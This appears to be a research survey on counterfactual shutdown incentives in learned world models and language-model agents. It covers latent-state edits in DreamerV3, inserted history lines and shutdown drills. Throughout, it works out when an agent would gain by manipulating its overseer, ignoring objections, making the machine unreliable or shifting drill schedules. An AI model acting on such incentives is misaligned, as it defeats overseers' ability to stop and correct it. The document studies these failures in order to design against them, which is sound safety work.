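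A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, concedes that the objection is strong for anything richer than a stop button. Its example is an agent that orders food for a meetup. In training, people mention at random moments what they want to eat, and the agent earns its reward by providing it. In use, they object just after the agent suggests something. One objection could be a coincidence, but after several the agent can infer that people are reacting to its suggestions. Their words are then no longer evidence of the hidden preference it was trained to serve, so it has no reason to heed them.

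Training won't correct this because long runs of coincidences are rare. If a wish happened to follow the agent's action one time in ten, the chance of five in a row would be 1 in 100,000. An agent that stopped listening after five such coincidences would lose almost nothing in training. The author rejects the obvious fix of letting the simulated people react a little, because it would give the agent some control over them again.

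The author still thinks the stop button avoids this problem, because one bit of information is enough and the agent acts on it at once. That may be right for an agent that runs for an hour. But over months, an overseer will react to the agent's behavior by asking questions, tightening inspections and voicing doubts, long before they want a shutdown. The agent could learn from these reactions that what people want depends on how it behaves.

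### How far back to revise

These proposals differ in how much of the past they change along with the shutdown. In the runaway-project example, the overseer has stopped the project, and the imagined world without the stop could differ from the actual one in three places. As before, *r* is the damage an overseer does by fighting back after a stop fails.

| What changes in the imagined world | The imagined overseer | Value of the lost future | Honesty | Manipulation |
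|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stop | Wants a stop and can't get one | 10 − *r* | 7 − *r*/2 | 6 |
| The overseer's mood as well | Content to let a runaway project finish | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| The project instead of the mood | Content, because the project is modest | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Intervening only on the shutdown gives the agent reason to fear a fight, and revising the project gives it an incentive to manage the news. Changing the overseer's choice along with the shutdown, as in the middle row, avoids both problems. The project is still runaway, so its full value of 10 counts, and the overseer is lenient, so nobody resists. Honesty therefore scores 7, however dangerous the overseer would be when thwarted. *Stop button* intervenes on the overseer's choice, and using *V*_f as the normal half of the objective gives the same result, 7 against 6.

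Stratified indifference is like the bottom row in one respect, because supposing that the overseer would have let the project finish implies that the project was probably modest. The agent can't exploit this, because the inference uses the overseer's behaviour under the default action. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a more recent proposal, has the agent predict its reward supposing that it prevents updates to its goal at no cost. This supposition makes a cut at the event, like the top row, though a designer could read "no cost" as ruling out a fight with the overseer too.

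The middle row is possible only if the overseer's decision has a cause, separate from the project, that could have been different. In the example this is the lenient mood, which coincides with a runaway project on about one day in 2,000. If the overseer followed a fixed rule to stop every runaway project, no background would combine a runaway project with a contented overseer, and backtracking could reach "no stop" only by making the project modest. A do-intervention could still impose the contentment, but a learned world model would have to predict the behaviour of an overseer unlike any it had seen.

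The mood must also affect the outcome only through the decision. An overseer who gives extra resources to projects on lenient days breaks this condition, as in the earlier variant of the example. The overseer's contentment must last, too. Suppose the imagined overseer is lenient when the decision comes, but with probability *q* becomes strict again later and does damage *r*. Honesty is then worth 7 − *qr*/2. If the overseer would destroy the whole project, *r* is 10 and the agent manipulates once *q* exceeds 0.2. *Stop button* avoids this by resetting the wish at every step of the simulation.

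That reset is possible in a learned model only if the model stores the overseer's wish separately from what the overseer knows. The post suggests training one network to predict physics and another to predict people, with the two connected only through people's bodies, so that a designer could swap in a person with different wishes. The author warns that the substitute might behave in ways no human would. An agent trained with it might then allow a shutdown only when people asked in that same unnatural way.

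## Editing the latent state of a recurrent world model

DreamerV3, an agent that learns inside its own world model, keeps whatever it retains about the past in one latent state, which determines everything it predicts next. Anything it retains about an overseer's wishes, including a decision to shut it down, is part of that state rather than stored separately. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which *Nature* published in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks using the same settings throughout.

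*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses DreamerV3 and two successors from 2026, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. The three models differ in how observations shape the latent state, but they share the same recurrent dynamics and a predictor of whether the episode will continue, which are the parts that matter for an imagined shutdown.

### How DreamerV3 imagines

The latent state has two parts. The *recurrent state*, *h*, is the model's memory. The *sampled latent*, *z*, describes the present moment and consists of several dozen variables, each with a small number of possible values. At every step of real experience, the model does the following:

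1. It computes the new *h* from the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the agent's last action.
2. An encoder network combines *h* with the current image and outputs probabilities for *z*. The model draws *z* at random from them.
3. Several small networks, called heads, read *h* and *z*. One predicts the reward, one reconstructs the image, and the *continuation head* predicts whether the episode goes on.

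During imagination the model has no image, so another network outputs probabilities for *z* from *h* alone, and the model draws *z* from those instead. Training pulls these probabilities towards the ones the encoder produces when given the image.

DreamerV3 learns behaviour from short imagined runs, which start from recorded situations and have a prediction horizon of 16 steps. A *critic* network learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, and an *actor* network learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead. A compensation term for imagined shutdowns would therefore affect behaviour by changing which actions the actor learns to choose during training.

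The continuation head enters this training through the return, the quantity that the actor tries to raise. In simplified form:

return = reward now + 0.997 × continuation flag × estimated return from the next step on

The continuation flag is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Suppose the reward now is 1 and the estimated return from the next step on is 200. The discounted return is about 200.4 if the episode continues and 1 if it ends, so the actor learns to avoid states that lead to the episode ending. An indifference scheme could replace the missing 199.4 with a compensation term. To calculate it, the scheme would edit the latent state so that the shutdown had not happened and take the critic's estimate for the edited state. The compensation would depend on everything the edit changed, including things the designer did not mean to change.

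### Where the causes are

DreamerV3 has no explicit link between the overseer's decision and the shutdown for a do-intervention to cut. Suppose the overseer decides at step 9 and the machine stops at step 10. An edit at step 10 can't alter the state from step 9, but the model's later predictions depend on the decision only through whatever trace of it remains in the summary in *h*. If the edit changes that trace, those predictions change just as they would if the past had been different.

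An edit is therefore interventional to the extent that it preserves the traces of the overseer's decision and the reasons for it, and backtracking to the extent that it revises those traces to fit the shutdown. Researchers can look for such traces with a *readout*, or probe, a simple function that estimates from the latent state whether the overseer decided on a shutdown. The readout is fitted on episodes where the answer is known.

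### Five ways to force a shutdown

The least invasive method is to override the continuation head's flag with 0. Neither *h* nor *z* depends on the flag, so the trace of the decision is unchanged, as a do-intervention requires. But the model still represents a running machine, without the effects of a shutdown. The return also excludes everything after that step, so it doesn't reflect whether the halt was safe or left machinery half built. Setting the flag to 1 after a real shutdown is no better, because the model must then predict onward from a stopped machine. If every training episode ended at the shutdown, the model had no training data for what comes next.

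A designer could instead add a "shutdown direction" to the latent state. To find one, they average the latent states from many shutdown episodes and subtract the average latent state from episodes in which the machine kept running. The difference contains everything that tends to accompany a shutdown, including the decision that usually precedes it. Adding it therefore makes the latent state look more like one that follows a decision to shut the machine down.

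Pasting in the whole latent state from a real shutdown episode avoids inventing a vector that the model has never encountered. However, the pasted state also carries that episode's history, so the project, the overseer's mood and the decision all come from the other episode. If the designer picks that episode at random, the method amounts to conditioning on a shutdown and discarding the facts of the actual case. Pasting in only *z* keeps the actual memory in *h*, but *h* may then represent an unconcerned overseer while *z* represents a machine that the overseer has just stopped. The architecture doesn't determine which of the two will have more influence on later predictions.

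A designer can also search for the nearest latent state that the continuation head classifies as an end. This resembles Liu and colleagues' smallest-displacement rule for backtracking, but it measures distance between latent states instead of between background causes. Whether the decision changes depends on how the designer measures distance. The search can also find a small change that flips the head's output without adding any other sign of a shutdown, much as altering a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The rest of the model would then continue as though the machine were running.

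Finally, the designer can feed in an observation of a shutdown, such as an image of the stopped machine, and let the encoder update the state. If the model has learned well, this works like conditioning on the new image and the actual history. The image is strong evidence that the overseer decided to stop the machine if the history left that decision open, but a fault becomes a more likely explanation if the model had just seen the overseer approve the project and leave. The image can't change *h* at the same step, so anything the model infers about the decision goes into *z* first and reaches *h* one step later.

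### How much of the decision comes along

A small example puts a number on the shutdown direction. Suppose the overseer decides on a shutdown in half of all episodes. A shutdown follows a decision with probability 0.95 and occurs without one with probability 0.05. In 1,000 episodes, the expected numbers are:

| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decided on a shutdown | 475 | 25 |
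| Overseer did not | 25 | 475 |

Now take a linear readout of the decision that is calibrated, so that its average over each column equals the share of episodes with a decision. That average is 475/500 = 0.95 for shutdown episodes and 25/500 = 0.05 for the rest. Because the readout is linear, adding the difference between the average states changes it by

0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

A do-intervention on the shutdown should leave the readout of the overseer's decision unchanged, because the decision is upstream of the shutdown. Adding the direction instead raises the readout by 0.90, whatever its value was in the actual episode. If the readout was 0 in a running episode, it becomes 0.90, and the model continues almost as if the overseer had ordered the shutdown. If the readout was already 1, it becomes 1.90, which isn't a probability.

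The result of feeding in an observation depends more on the evidence the model already had. Observing a shutdown multiplies the odds of a decision by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the decision's probability was 50%, it would rise to 95%, but if good evidence against a decision had put it at 1%, it would rise only to about 16%.

The search for the nearest state can give either answer. Suppose the latent state has one coordinate for the shutdown and another for the decision, and the head takes only the shutdown coordinate as input. With ordinary distance, the smallest change moves only that coordinate and leaves the decision unchanged. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, treats a change as smaller if it follows the correlations in the data. The smallest change then moves the decision by 0.90, as an edit along the shutdown direction does. In a trained network, a single coordinate may mix the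 shutdown and the decision, so even ordinary distance doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same.

An obvious repair is to remove the part of the shutdown direction that changes the decision readout. The edit then produces a shutdown without changing the readout. But most running episodes contain no decision, so the edit usually produces a shutdown that nobody decided on. Only 25 of the 1,000 episodes (2.5%) have this combination, and in all of them something else, such as a fault, stopped the machine. The model will therefore tend to predict what follows a fault, perhaps including a repair crew's visit. If shutdowns never occurred without a decision, the edited state would lie outside the training support, the range of situations in which the model's predictions are reliable.

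The repair also covers only causes that the designer has a readout for. For example, the overseer may have decided on a shutdown because an alarm went off. Removing the decision from the direction doesn't necessarily remove the alarm, and a model that still represents the alarm may predict that the overseer will soon act on it.

### Measuring the leak

In the runaway-project example, the agent's motive to manipulate the overseer depends on *w*, the weight that backtracking gives to the possibility that the stopped project was modest (worth 4) rather than runaway (worth 10). With a latent edit, *w* depends on the edit and the network, and researchers can measure it.

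An experimenter would start from a latent state in which the overseer has just stopped the project. If the agent has been honest, the project must be runaway, so a good readout gives a probability of 1 that it is. The experimenter then applies the "no shutdown" edit, takes the readout again, and records the drop in probability as *w*. If the probability falls to 0.8, *w* is 0.2, the value of the stopped project is 10 − 6*w* = 8.8, and honesty is worth 7 − 3*w* = 6.4, which is more than the 6 the agent gets from manipulation. If the probability falls to 0.6, the stopped project is valued at 7.6 and honesty is worth only 5.8, so the agent manipulates.

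The table shows what each edit would do in this example if the readout were perfect. Among the projects that the overseer doesn't stop, about one in a thousand is runaway.

| How the edit removes the shutdown | Probability of a runaway project afterwards | *w* | Honesty (manipulation = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the continuation flag | 1 | 0 | No reliable value, since the state still shows a stopped project |
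| Add the average difference between unstopped and stopped projects | 0.001 | 0.999 | About 4 |
| Paste in the state of a random unstopped project | 0.001 on average | 0.999 on average | About 4 |
| Search for the nearest state without a stop | Depends on the distance | 0 to 1 | 4 to 7 |
| Feed in an observation of no stop, when the model had already seen that the project was runaway | 1 | 0 | 7 |
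| Feed in the same observation, when the model had seen nothing that revealed the project's type | 0.001 | 0.999 | About 4 |

The last two rows use the same method and differ only in the model's earlier observations. When those observations had already made the project's type clear, a lenient overseer is the only remaining explanation for the missing stop. When they hadn't, the model infers from the missing stop that the project was modest, so the agent's compensation falls to the value of a modest project.

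When the stakes are high, the threshold for *w* can be as low as 2%, so an error of a few percentage points in the readout could hide the problem. An average over ordinary episodes may also be misleading, because the actor learns from the payments. If the edit overvalues some kinds of stopped project, training will steer the agent towards choosing those projects and getting them stopped, even if they were rare when the researchers measured *w*.

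A low *w* doesn't rule out Taylor's resistance problem, since the edited state may still represent an overseer who wants a shutdown. A second readout, of whether the overseer wants a shutdown, would detect this.

### What a latent state keeps and what it discards

All of this assumes that the latent state still contains the decision and the project's type. Training encourages the network to keep information that helps with prediction, but does little to preserve anything else. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reviews the theory behind this. A useful state must preserve whatever the relevant futures depend on, and related work studies which distinctions a model can drop without changing its predictions of rewards and what happens next.

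If the same things happen after a machine stops, whether the overseer or a fault stopped it, the network can discard the difference. The overseer's decision then couldn't be read from the latent state before or after an edit. The edit would seem to leave the decision unchanged, but only because the state no longer encoded it.

Losing the project's type does more harm. Once stopped, a runaway project and a modest one may look alike, and both earn no further reward. If the latent state drops the distinction, no later edit can recover that this project was worth 10. The model can only fill in a typical value, perhaps 7 if it averages over all projects, or 4 if it has learned that the projects still running are modest. An interventional counterfactual needs the facts of the actual case, but an ordinary predictor may have discarded them because no actual future depended on them.

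A designer can reduce this problem by saving the latent state from just before the shutdown and editing that instead. The designer could also change the training. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) has a model imagine several alternative action sequences from the same history, and adds a training signal to keep them distinct in its latent dynamics. A similar signal could train a model to retain whatever distinguishes a future with a shutdown from one without. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct the current image, which helps it retain what is visible, but a decision made ten minutes ago may not be visible.

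The readout of *w* also has to be taken from the right place. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested six places in DreamerV3 that might hold information about a current task variable, at four stages of training. The encoder's probabilities for *z* passed the tests at every stage. The recurrent state *h*, the sampled *z* and the two together failed at every stage, and even 1,024 samples of *z* weren't enough to match the probabilities. Imagined rollouts run on *h* and the sampled *z*, so a researcher might find the project's type in the encoder's probabilities even though the state that the rollout starts from carries it poorly.

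Sampling also adds noise. According to *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026), Dreamer draws a single latent state for each imagined run, so it doesn't track competing hypotheses at once. When the project's type is uncertain, one run may follow a runaway project and the next a modest one, so measuring *w* requires many runs from the same starting point.

### Why recordings do not settle the matter

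Even a network that remembers everything may have learned the wrong causal structure. The 1,000 episodes in the table above fit at least three accounts of what happened:

- The overseer's decision causes the shutdown.
- The machine stops by itself, and the overseer usually approves the stop afterwards.
- An alarm both stops the machine and leads the overseer to decide on a shutdown.

All three accounts can produce the same four numbers, but they imply different effects for a forced shutdown. In the approval account, the shutdown influences the decision, so forcing a shutdown should raise the probability of a decision by 0.90, and the shutdown direction would be correct. In the other two accounts, forcing a shutdown should have no effect on the decision.

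Timestamps can rule out the approval story, but they can't always show whether the decision causes the shutdown or an alarm causes both. If the decision causes the shutdown, talking the overseer out of it lowers the chance of a shutdown from 0.95 to 0.05, but if an alarm causes both, persuasion doesn't change that chance. Two world models could therefore fit the recordings equally well, yet only one would give the agent a reason to manipulate the overseer.

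Backtracking is limited too, because it can't always distinguish models with different causal arrows. In Proposition 8 of their paper, von Kügelgen and colleagues state that if two causal models with the same variables produce the same outcome for every setting of the background, they agree on every backtracking counterfactual. In the simplest example, X and Y always equal a background value U. This could be because X causes Y, Y causes X, or U sets both. In all three models, if X had been different, Y would have been different too. Only a do-intervention separates them, since forcing X to change affects Y only if X causes Y.

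If researchers found that "shutdown" and "decision" always changed together in a network's imagination, they would have learned how the network backtracks but not which event it represents as the cause. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, identifying the probabilities of interventional counterfactuals requires full knowledge of the causal laws, which is hard to obtain in practice.

Experiments can supply some of the missing information. *Do-JEPA* (2026) assumes that interventions can identify hidden causal variables where observations can't. An agent constantly runs such experiments through its own actions, but its overseer decides when to shut it down. A model that learns only from recordings doesn't choose the actions either. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presents one such system, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the game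 Minecraft purely from recorded data.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) leaves open whether world models learn how the world responds to interventions or only which continuations are plausible. It predicts that models with a single undivided state will handle changed actions well if they saw that kind of action in training, but will degrade sharply on interventions on unfamiliar objects and on delayed effects. It acknowledges that this prediction may be wrong. A forced shutdown would be a hard case for such models if its main consequence were the overseer's reaction an hour later.

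A designer could collect the necessary data with shutdown drills, in which a coin toss decides whether the machine stops, whatever the overseer wants. A shutdown direction computed from drills alone would not move the decision readout, because the coin toss is independent of the decision. The drills have to be labelled so that the designer can separate them from other episodes. If one episode in ten were a drill and the designer averaged over all episodes, the direction would still move the readout by 0.81.

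### What happens when researchers edit world models

The experiments below edit balls, velocities, terrain and the posture of simple simulated machines. None edits a shutdown or any other event that depends on a person's decision. They do test whether a change to the latent state has the intended effect and whether that effect lasts, both of which a shutdown edit would need.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied models that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear readouts recovered the paddle's position in Breakout almost perfectly and the ball's horizontal position fairly well. Zhang then shifted the internal state of one model, IRIS, along the directions that the readouts used. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, so the model uses this information. But the test measured only how much the predictions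 changed, so an edit to the ball that also moved the paddle would have passed.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* describes a stricter experiment with two simulated discs that move around a box and collide. The simulator produced pairs of trajectories that were identical up to a chosen moment, when one disc's velocity changed in one of them. The researchers fed both versions to a recurrent network with a 192-number state and recorded how the two resulting states differed. They extracted four directions from 1,024 such differences, along with a rule for how far to move along each to obtain a requested velocity. They then edited the state once and let the network run for 12 steps without observations.

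Two of three newly trained networks passed the test. The third succeeded in 97% of cases where the edit affected a collision, but in only 71% of cases without a collision. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks. Edits to a disc's position failed the specificity checks, which compared them with random edits and with edits to the wrong disc.

This method avoids the 0.90 leak because both trajectories in a pair share the same past, so the difference between them contains the new velocity and its consequences but none of the usual causes of such a velocity. The pairs serve the same purpose as shutdown drills. Training on them also helped. When the researchers changed both components of a disc's velocity by feeding in an altered observation, the typical error at the end of the run was 0.179 for networks trained only on ordinary trajectories, 0.130 for networks that had also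 seen single-component changes, and 0.050 for those that had seen both kinds of change. A simulator can produce such pairs at will. For an overseer's decisions, somebody would have to run the drills or build a simulator that includes the overseer.

In a follow-up, Chen and Liu traced the edit through later steps. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of it, measured by squared size, still lay in the original four directions. But when they carried those directions forward through the network's own dynamics, the transported directions captured 87% to 97% of the change, so the edit hadn't dispersed at random. A shutdown edit might therefore leave the decision alone at first and then alter it one step later, as the network mixes the change into the rest of its memory. Researchers would have to measure *w* along the whole rollout, not just at the moment of the edit.

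The most direct evidence about DreamerV3 comes from *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested ten ways of computing an edit to correct a faulty prediction, on three world models and three tasks, using 229 events. The tasks were Crafter (a survival game on a grid), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and CoinRun (a platform game). They scored the prediction at the moment of the edit and then over the next eight steps, with no further help.

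One of the ten methods was a difference of averages, built in the same way as a shutdown direction. On DreamerV3 it had almost no lasting effect, changing the score by −0.04 points on Crafter, +0.03 on Cartpole and +0.01 on CoinRun. Pasting in the values that the model computed from the real image at the same moment of the same episode produced lasting gains of 1.24, 0.92 and 1.20 points on the same tasks. Pasting produced lasting gains in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat every computed edit in all of them except DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where a method trained to minimise the error in the edited image gained 3.22 points.

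So the 0.90 in the linear example describes what a shutdown direction contains, but editing along that direction may have little effect in a real network. A weak effect isn't reassuring, because an edit that fails to produce a shutdown can't be used to set a compensation term. The paste that worked can't be used here either, because it relied on an image of what really happened, and there is no image of a shutdown that didn't happen.

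Yao and colleagues also found where the edits persist. They edited the probabilities for *z*, left *h* untouched, and one step later restored either *z* or *h* to its unedited value. On Cartpole, an edit trained for its later effects had a gain of 4.95 points between steps 9 and 24. Restoring *z* removed 0.18 points of this gain, while restoring *h* removed 4.68. The lasting effect therefore depends mostly on *h*, the memory in which the model also summarises the past. A shutdown edit that lasted would probably have to be stored in the same numbers as any trace of the overseer's decision.

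Of the 90 combinations of editing method, model and task, 68 performed worse on new episodes than on the ones used to tune them, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. A value of *w* measured during development might shift similarly when the agent meets new situations.

A readout can also be accurate about the present while the rollout goes wrong. Vakalis tested three versions of LeWorldModel, a world model trained on video, on a simulated running robot. A readout recovered the robot's current speed reasonably well from the latent state. But when the model predicted how different actions would change the speed over five steps, its predictions were worse than assuming the actions made no difference. The predicted effects on speed were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, and in the latent state they pointed in almost entirely the wrong direction. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, didn't fail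 this badly, but their predictions were still less accurate than the same readout applied to the real outcomes. A low *w* in the readout should therefore be checked against the imagined future, to see whether the project still grows as a runaway project would.

Some researchers are trying to build latent states that keep different kinds of information apart. *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts information into four groups by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change in the latent state was in the groups that don't affect reward. But the model planned no better than random in environments that were absent from training. This method would probably also put a shutdown and the decision behind it in the same group, because both affect the reward and an agent that can talk to its overseer can influence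 both.

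## Writing a shutdown into the history that a sequence model reads

A *sequence model*, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a series from all the items before it. An agent built on one keeps its record of events as text, so a designer can make it imagine a shutdown by adding a line to the record, such as "10:40: machine stopped", and letting the model continue, rather than by editing a vector. The line doesn't mention the overseer, but in the model's training records such lines usually followed a decision, so the model may continue as though the overseer had made one.

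### A box that the model opened itself

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that any box the expert opens will contain the prize.

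Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. Once "opened box 1" is in its history, it is certain of a prize:

P(prize | opened box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

In the first line, the model treats its own random choice as the expert's. The expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there, so the model infers that it is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The second line leaves out the inference and gives the right answer.

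The error can also outweigh real evidence. In their second example, the model plays five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, each play multiplies the odds in favour of that machine over any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while a loss only divides them by 3. So playing a machine and losing doubles those odds. In one simulated run, the model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated its choices as do-interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

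*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then treats its own guess as if an informed writer had supplied the name, and repeats it. The researchers measured the effect in a game where the player must find the code to a padlock. The experts in the training data knew the code, so the model predicted that its own guesses would work too. Its delusion score, which is 0 when predictions match reality, fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after further training on its own games.

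Ortega and colleagues propose a similar remedy. During training, the model makes a choice, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then says what they would have done, and the model is trained to predict that answer. Because the model chose without access to the hidden fact, its past choices carry no information about that fact, and it learns to treat them as do-interventions. Recordings can't replace the expert because, if the model opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording doesn't show what happens next, and another recording may come from a day when the prize was elsewhere.

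This remedy doesn't cover an inserted shutdown, because it applies only to the model's own actions. A shutdown by the overseer reaches the model as an observation, and Ortega and colleagues note that their training doesn't teach the model about interventions on observations. They recommend treating an ordinary symbol and its forced version as two different symbols and training the model on each.

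### What the inserted line implies

In the earlier example of latent edits, the overseer decides on a shutdown half of the time. A shutdown follows 95% of these decisions and also happens 5% of the time without one. A model that reads an inserted shutdown line therefore infers

P(decision | shutdown) = 0.95

P(decision | do(shutdown)) = 0.5

The difference affects what the model predicts next. Suppose the overseer cancels the project after 80% of the shutdowns they decided on and 10% of the others. After the inserted line, the model predicts a cancellation with probability (0.95 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.765. Under the do-intervention, the probability is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45.

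If the agent's objective includes the value of an imagined shutdown, the first calculation gives it a motive to tamper. Suppose each cancellation loses the agent 10 units. The agent could make the machine unreliable, so that it stopped on 50% of the days without a decision instead of 5%. The probability of a decision given a shutdown line would then be 0.66, and the predicted chance of cancellation would fall from 76.5% to about 56%. The agent would gain about 2 units because shutdowns had become weaker evidence of a decision, even though their effects had not changed. Under do(shutdown), the chance of cancellation stays at 45%, so the agent has no such motive.

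The two calculations agree if the earlier text already settles what the overseer decided.

### The same fault in models used for planning

In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) found this fault in *partial models*, which predict the result of a plan without predicting everything the agent would see along the way. MuZero uses one. In their example, an agent goes into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. An agent that decided to hug before seeing the bear would get an average reward of 0.25.

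But an experienced agent hugs only teddy bears. A model trained on its actions and rewards, but not on which bear it met, learns to predict a reward close to 1 for going to the forest and hugging. If staying at home earns 0.6, a planner that uses this model goes to the forest, even though the best behaviour there averages only 0.5.

Adding some random actions to the training data helps little. If the experienced agent acts randomly a fraction ε of the time, the model values hugging at 1 − 0.75ε, so the planner keeps choosing the forest unless more than 53% of actions are random. Rezende and colleagues point out that an agent that ignored what it saw when choosing actions would need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations.

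The proposed correction is to record the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. Everything the agent saw affects its action only through this intention. The model learns how likely each intention is and what follows each combination of intention and action. To evaluate a forced hug, it averages over the intentions at their original probabilities, which gives (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = 0.25. It can also evaluate following the intention, which earns 0.5, so the planner stays at home. Some exploration is still necessary, because every action has to occur with every intention.

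In tests with learned models, only the uncorrected version failed the bear task, and it also scored lower in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze where food was equally likely to be on either side, the corrected model imagined finding food about half the time, while the uncorrected model imagined finding it too often. Later in training, when the agent had nearly stopped exploring, the corrected model also imagined finding food too often.

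For a shutdown, the overseer's recorded decision could serve as the intention. The model would learn how often cancellations follow a shutdown with and without a decision, then weight the two cases equally to get 45%. Rezende and colleagues could choose a variable inside the agent's own program, where they knew that nothing bypassed it, but an alarm might bypass the overseer's recorded decision by both stopping the machine and leading to a cancellation later. The estimate for shutdowns without a decision would also depend on the few episodes in which a fault probably stopped the machine.

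### Forced text in recent language models

Larger models still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked language models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the record was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the record as someone who makes mistakes would.

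Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They might still draw on what an inserted shutdown implies, since any sensible continuation of the story has to refer to the shutdown.

The effect of an insertion may also depend on where it goes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted one sentence into partly finished reasoning, saying that the agent's second-choice action was correct. This shifted the agent towards that action, mainly because of what the sentence said. The shift was smaller when the sentence came later in the reasoning.

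In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) tested more directly whether a model revises the causes of a forced fact. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. When they raised a price, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products were more expensive. As a result, its simulated shoppers bought more as prices rose from low levels, whereas about 1,000 real people in a survey bought less.

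Adding background facts to the prompt helped only up to a point. When the prompt included a competitor's price, simulated shoppers, unlike real ones, always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range reduced the error of every model Gui and Toubia tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

A model may also detect that a line was planted. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that language models with training beyond text prediction recognise their own output and react to it. If such a model detected a planted shutdown line, it might continue with a story about tampering instead of one about a shutdown.

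### Shutdown drills

Gui and Toubia's result suggests the main repair, which is to train the model on shutdown drills and record the random draw behind each one. Taylor's three-sided die was a thought experiment, but a drill uses a real draw. Since the draw is independent of the overseer's decision,

P(decision | shutdown, drill) = P(decision | do(shutdown)) = 0.5

Conditioning and intervening give the same result, so a model can learn the right answer through ordinary training on the records. To make it imagine a shutdown, the designer writes that a drill took place and that the draw stopped the machine.

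The record has to include the random draw that determined the shutdown. If one episode in ten were a drill with an even chance of a stop, and the record didn't mark drills, the probability that a recorded shutdown came from a decision rather than the draw would still be 0.905.

Gui and Toubia also tested this label by training GPT-4o mini on their survey mixed with irrelevant records of Amazon purchases. The average error was 0.233 when neither the training prompts nor the test prompts mentioned the random prices, and 0.120 when both did. Mentioning them only in the test prompts gave 0.126, so most of the improvement came from making the question clear at test time. These results support labelling the draw, but they are about shoppers and don't show how well a model would predict an overseer.

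Drills also have to cover enough different situations. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that recordings can fail to reveal an action's effects for two separate reasons. A hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome, or the action may never occur in some situations. Choosing drill days at random solves the first problem but not the second. If 1% of days have a drill and a particular danger arises on 1% of days, 10,000 days will include about one drill during that danger.

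The model can't be relied on to predict correctly where its training data has gaps. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trained world models on expert behaviour and tested them on new combinations of familiar situations and actions. The models consistently made errors, even when they received the exact positions of objects instead of images. In one case, the experts had nearly always moved towards a block when far from it, and the model became less sensitive to the action it was given in that situation.

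A simulator that included the overseer would greatly reduce the resources that drills need. *Do-JEPA* runs the same saved situation twice, with and without an action, and trains a model to predict the difference. This reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model that saw the same runs as separate examples.

Designers would have to repeat the drills as the agent changed. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a world model that kept learning alongside the agent predicted about 74% of the steps that ended an episode in a text-based science game, compared with about half for a model that stopped learning.

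Finally, the draw, including the timing of drills, must not depend on anything in the situation. Suppose half of all projects involve dangerous machinery, and staff postpone 80% of the drills on those projects. Given that a drill takes place, the probability that the project involves dangerous machinery is then 1/6 instead of 1/2. An agent that could influence the schedule would have a reason to move drills to easy days, because its imagined shutdowns would then go better.

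### From drills to shutdowns that someone chose

A drill shows what happens when the machine stops for no reason. In the cancellation example, the project ends after 45% of such shutdowns but after 80% of the shutdowns the overseer chose. An agent that planned for the 45% rate would be badly prepared for most real shutdowns.

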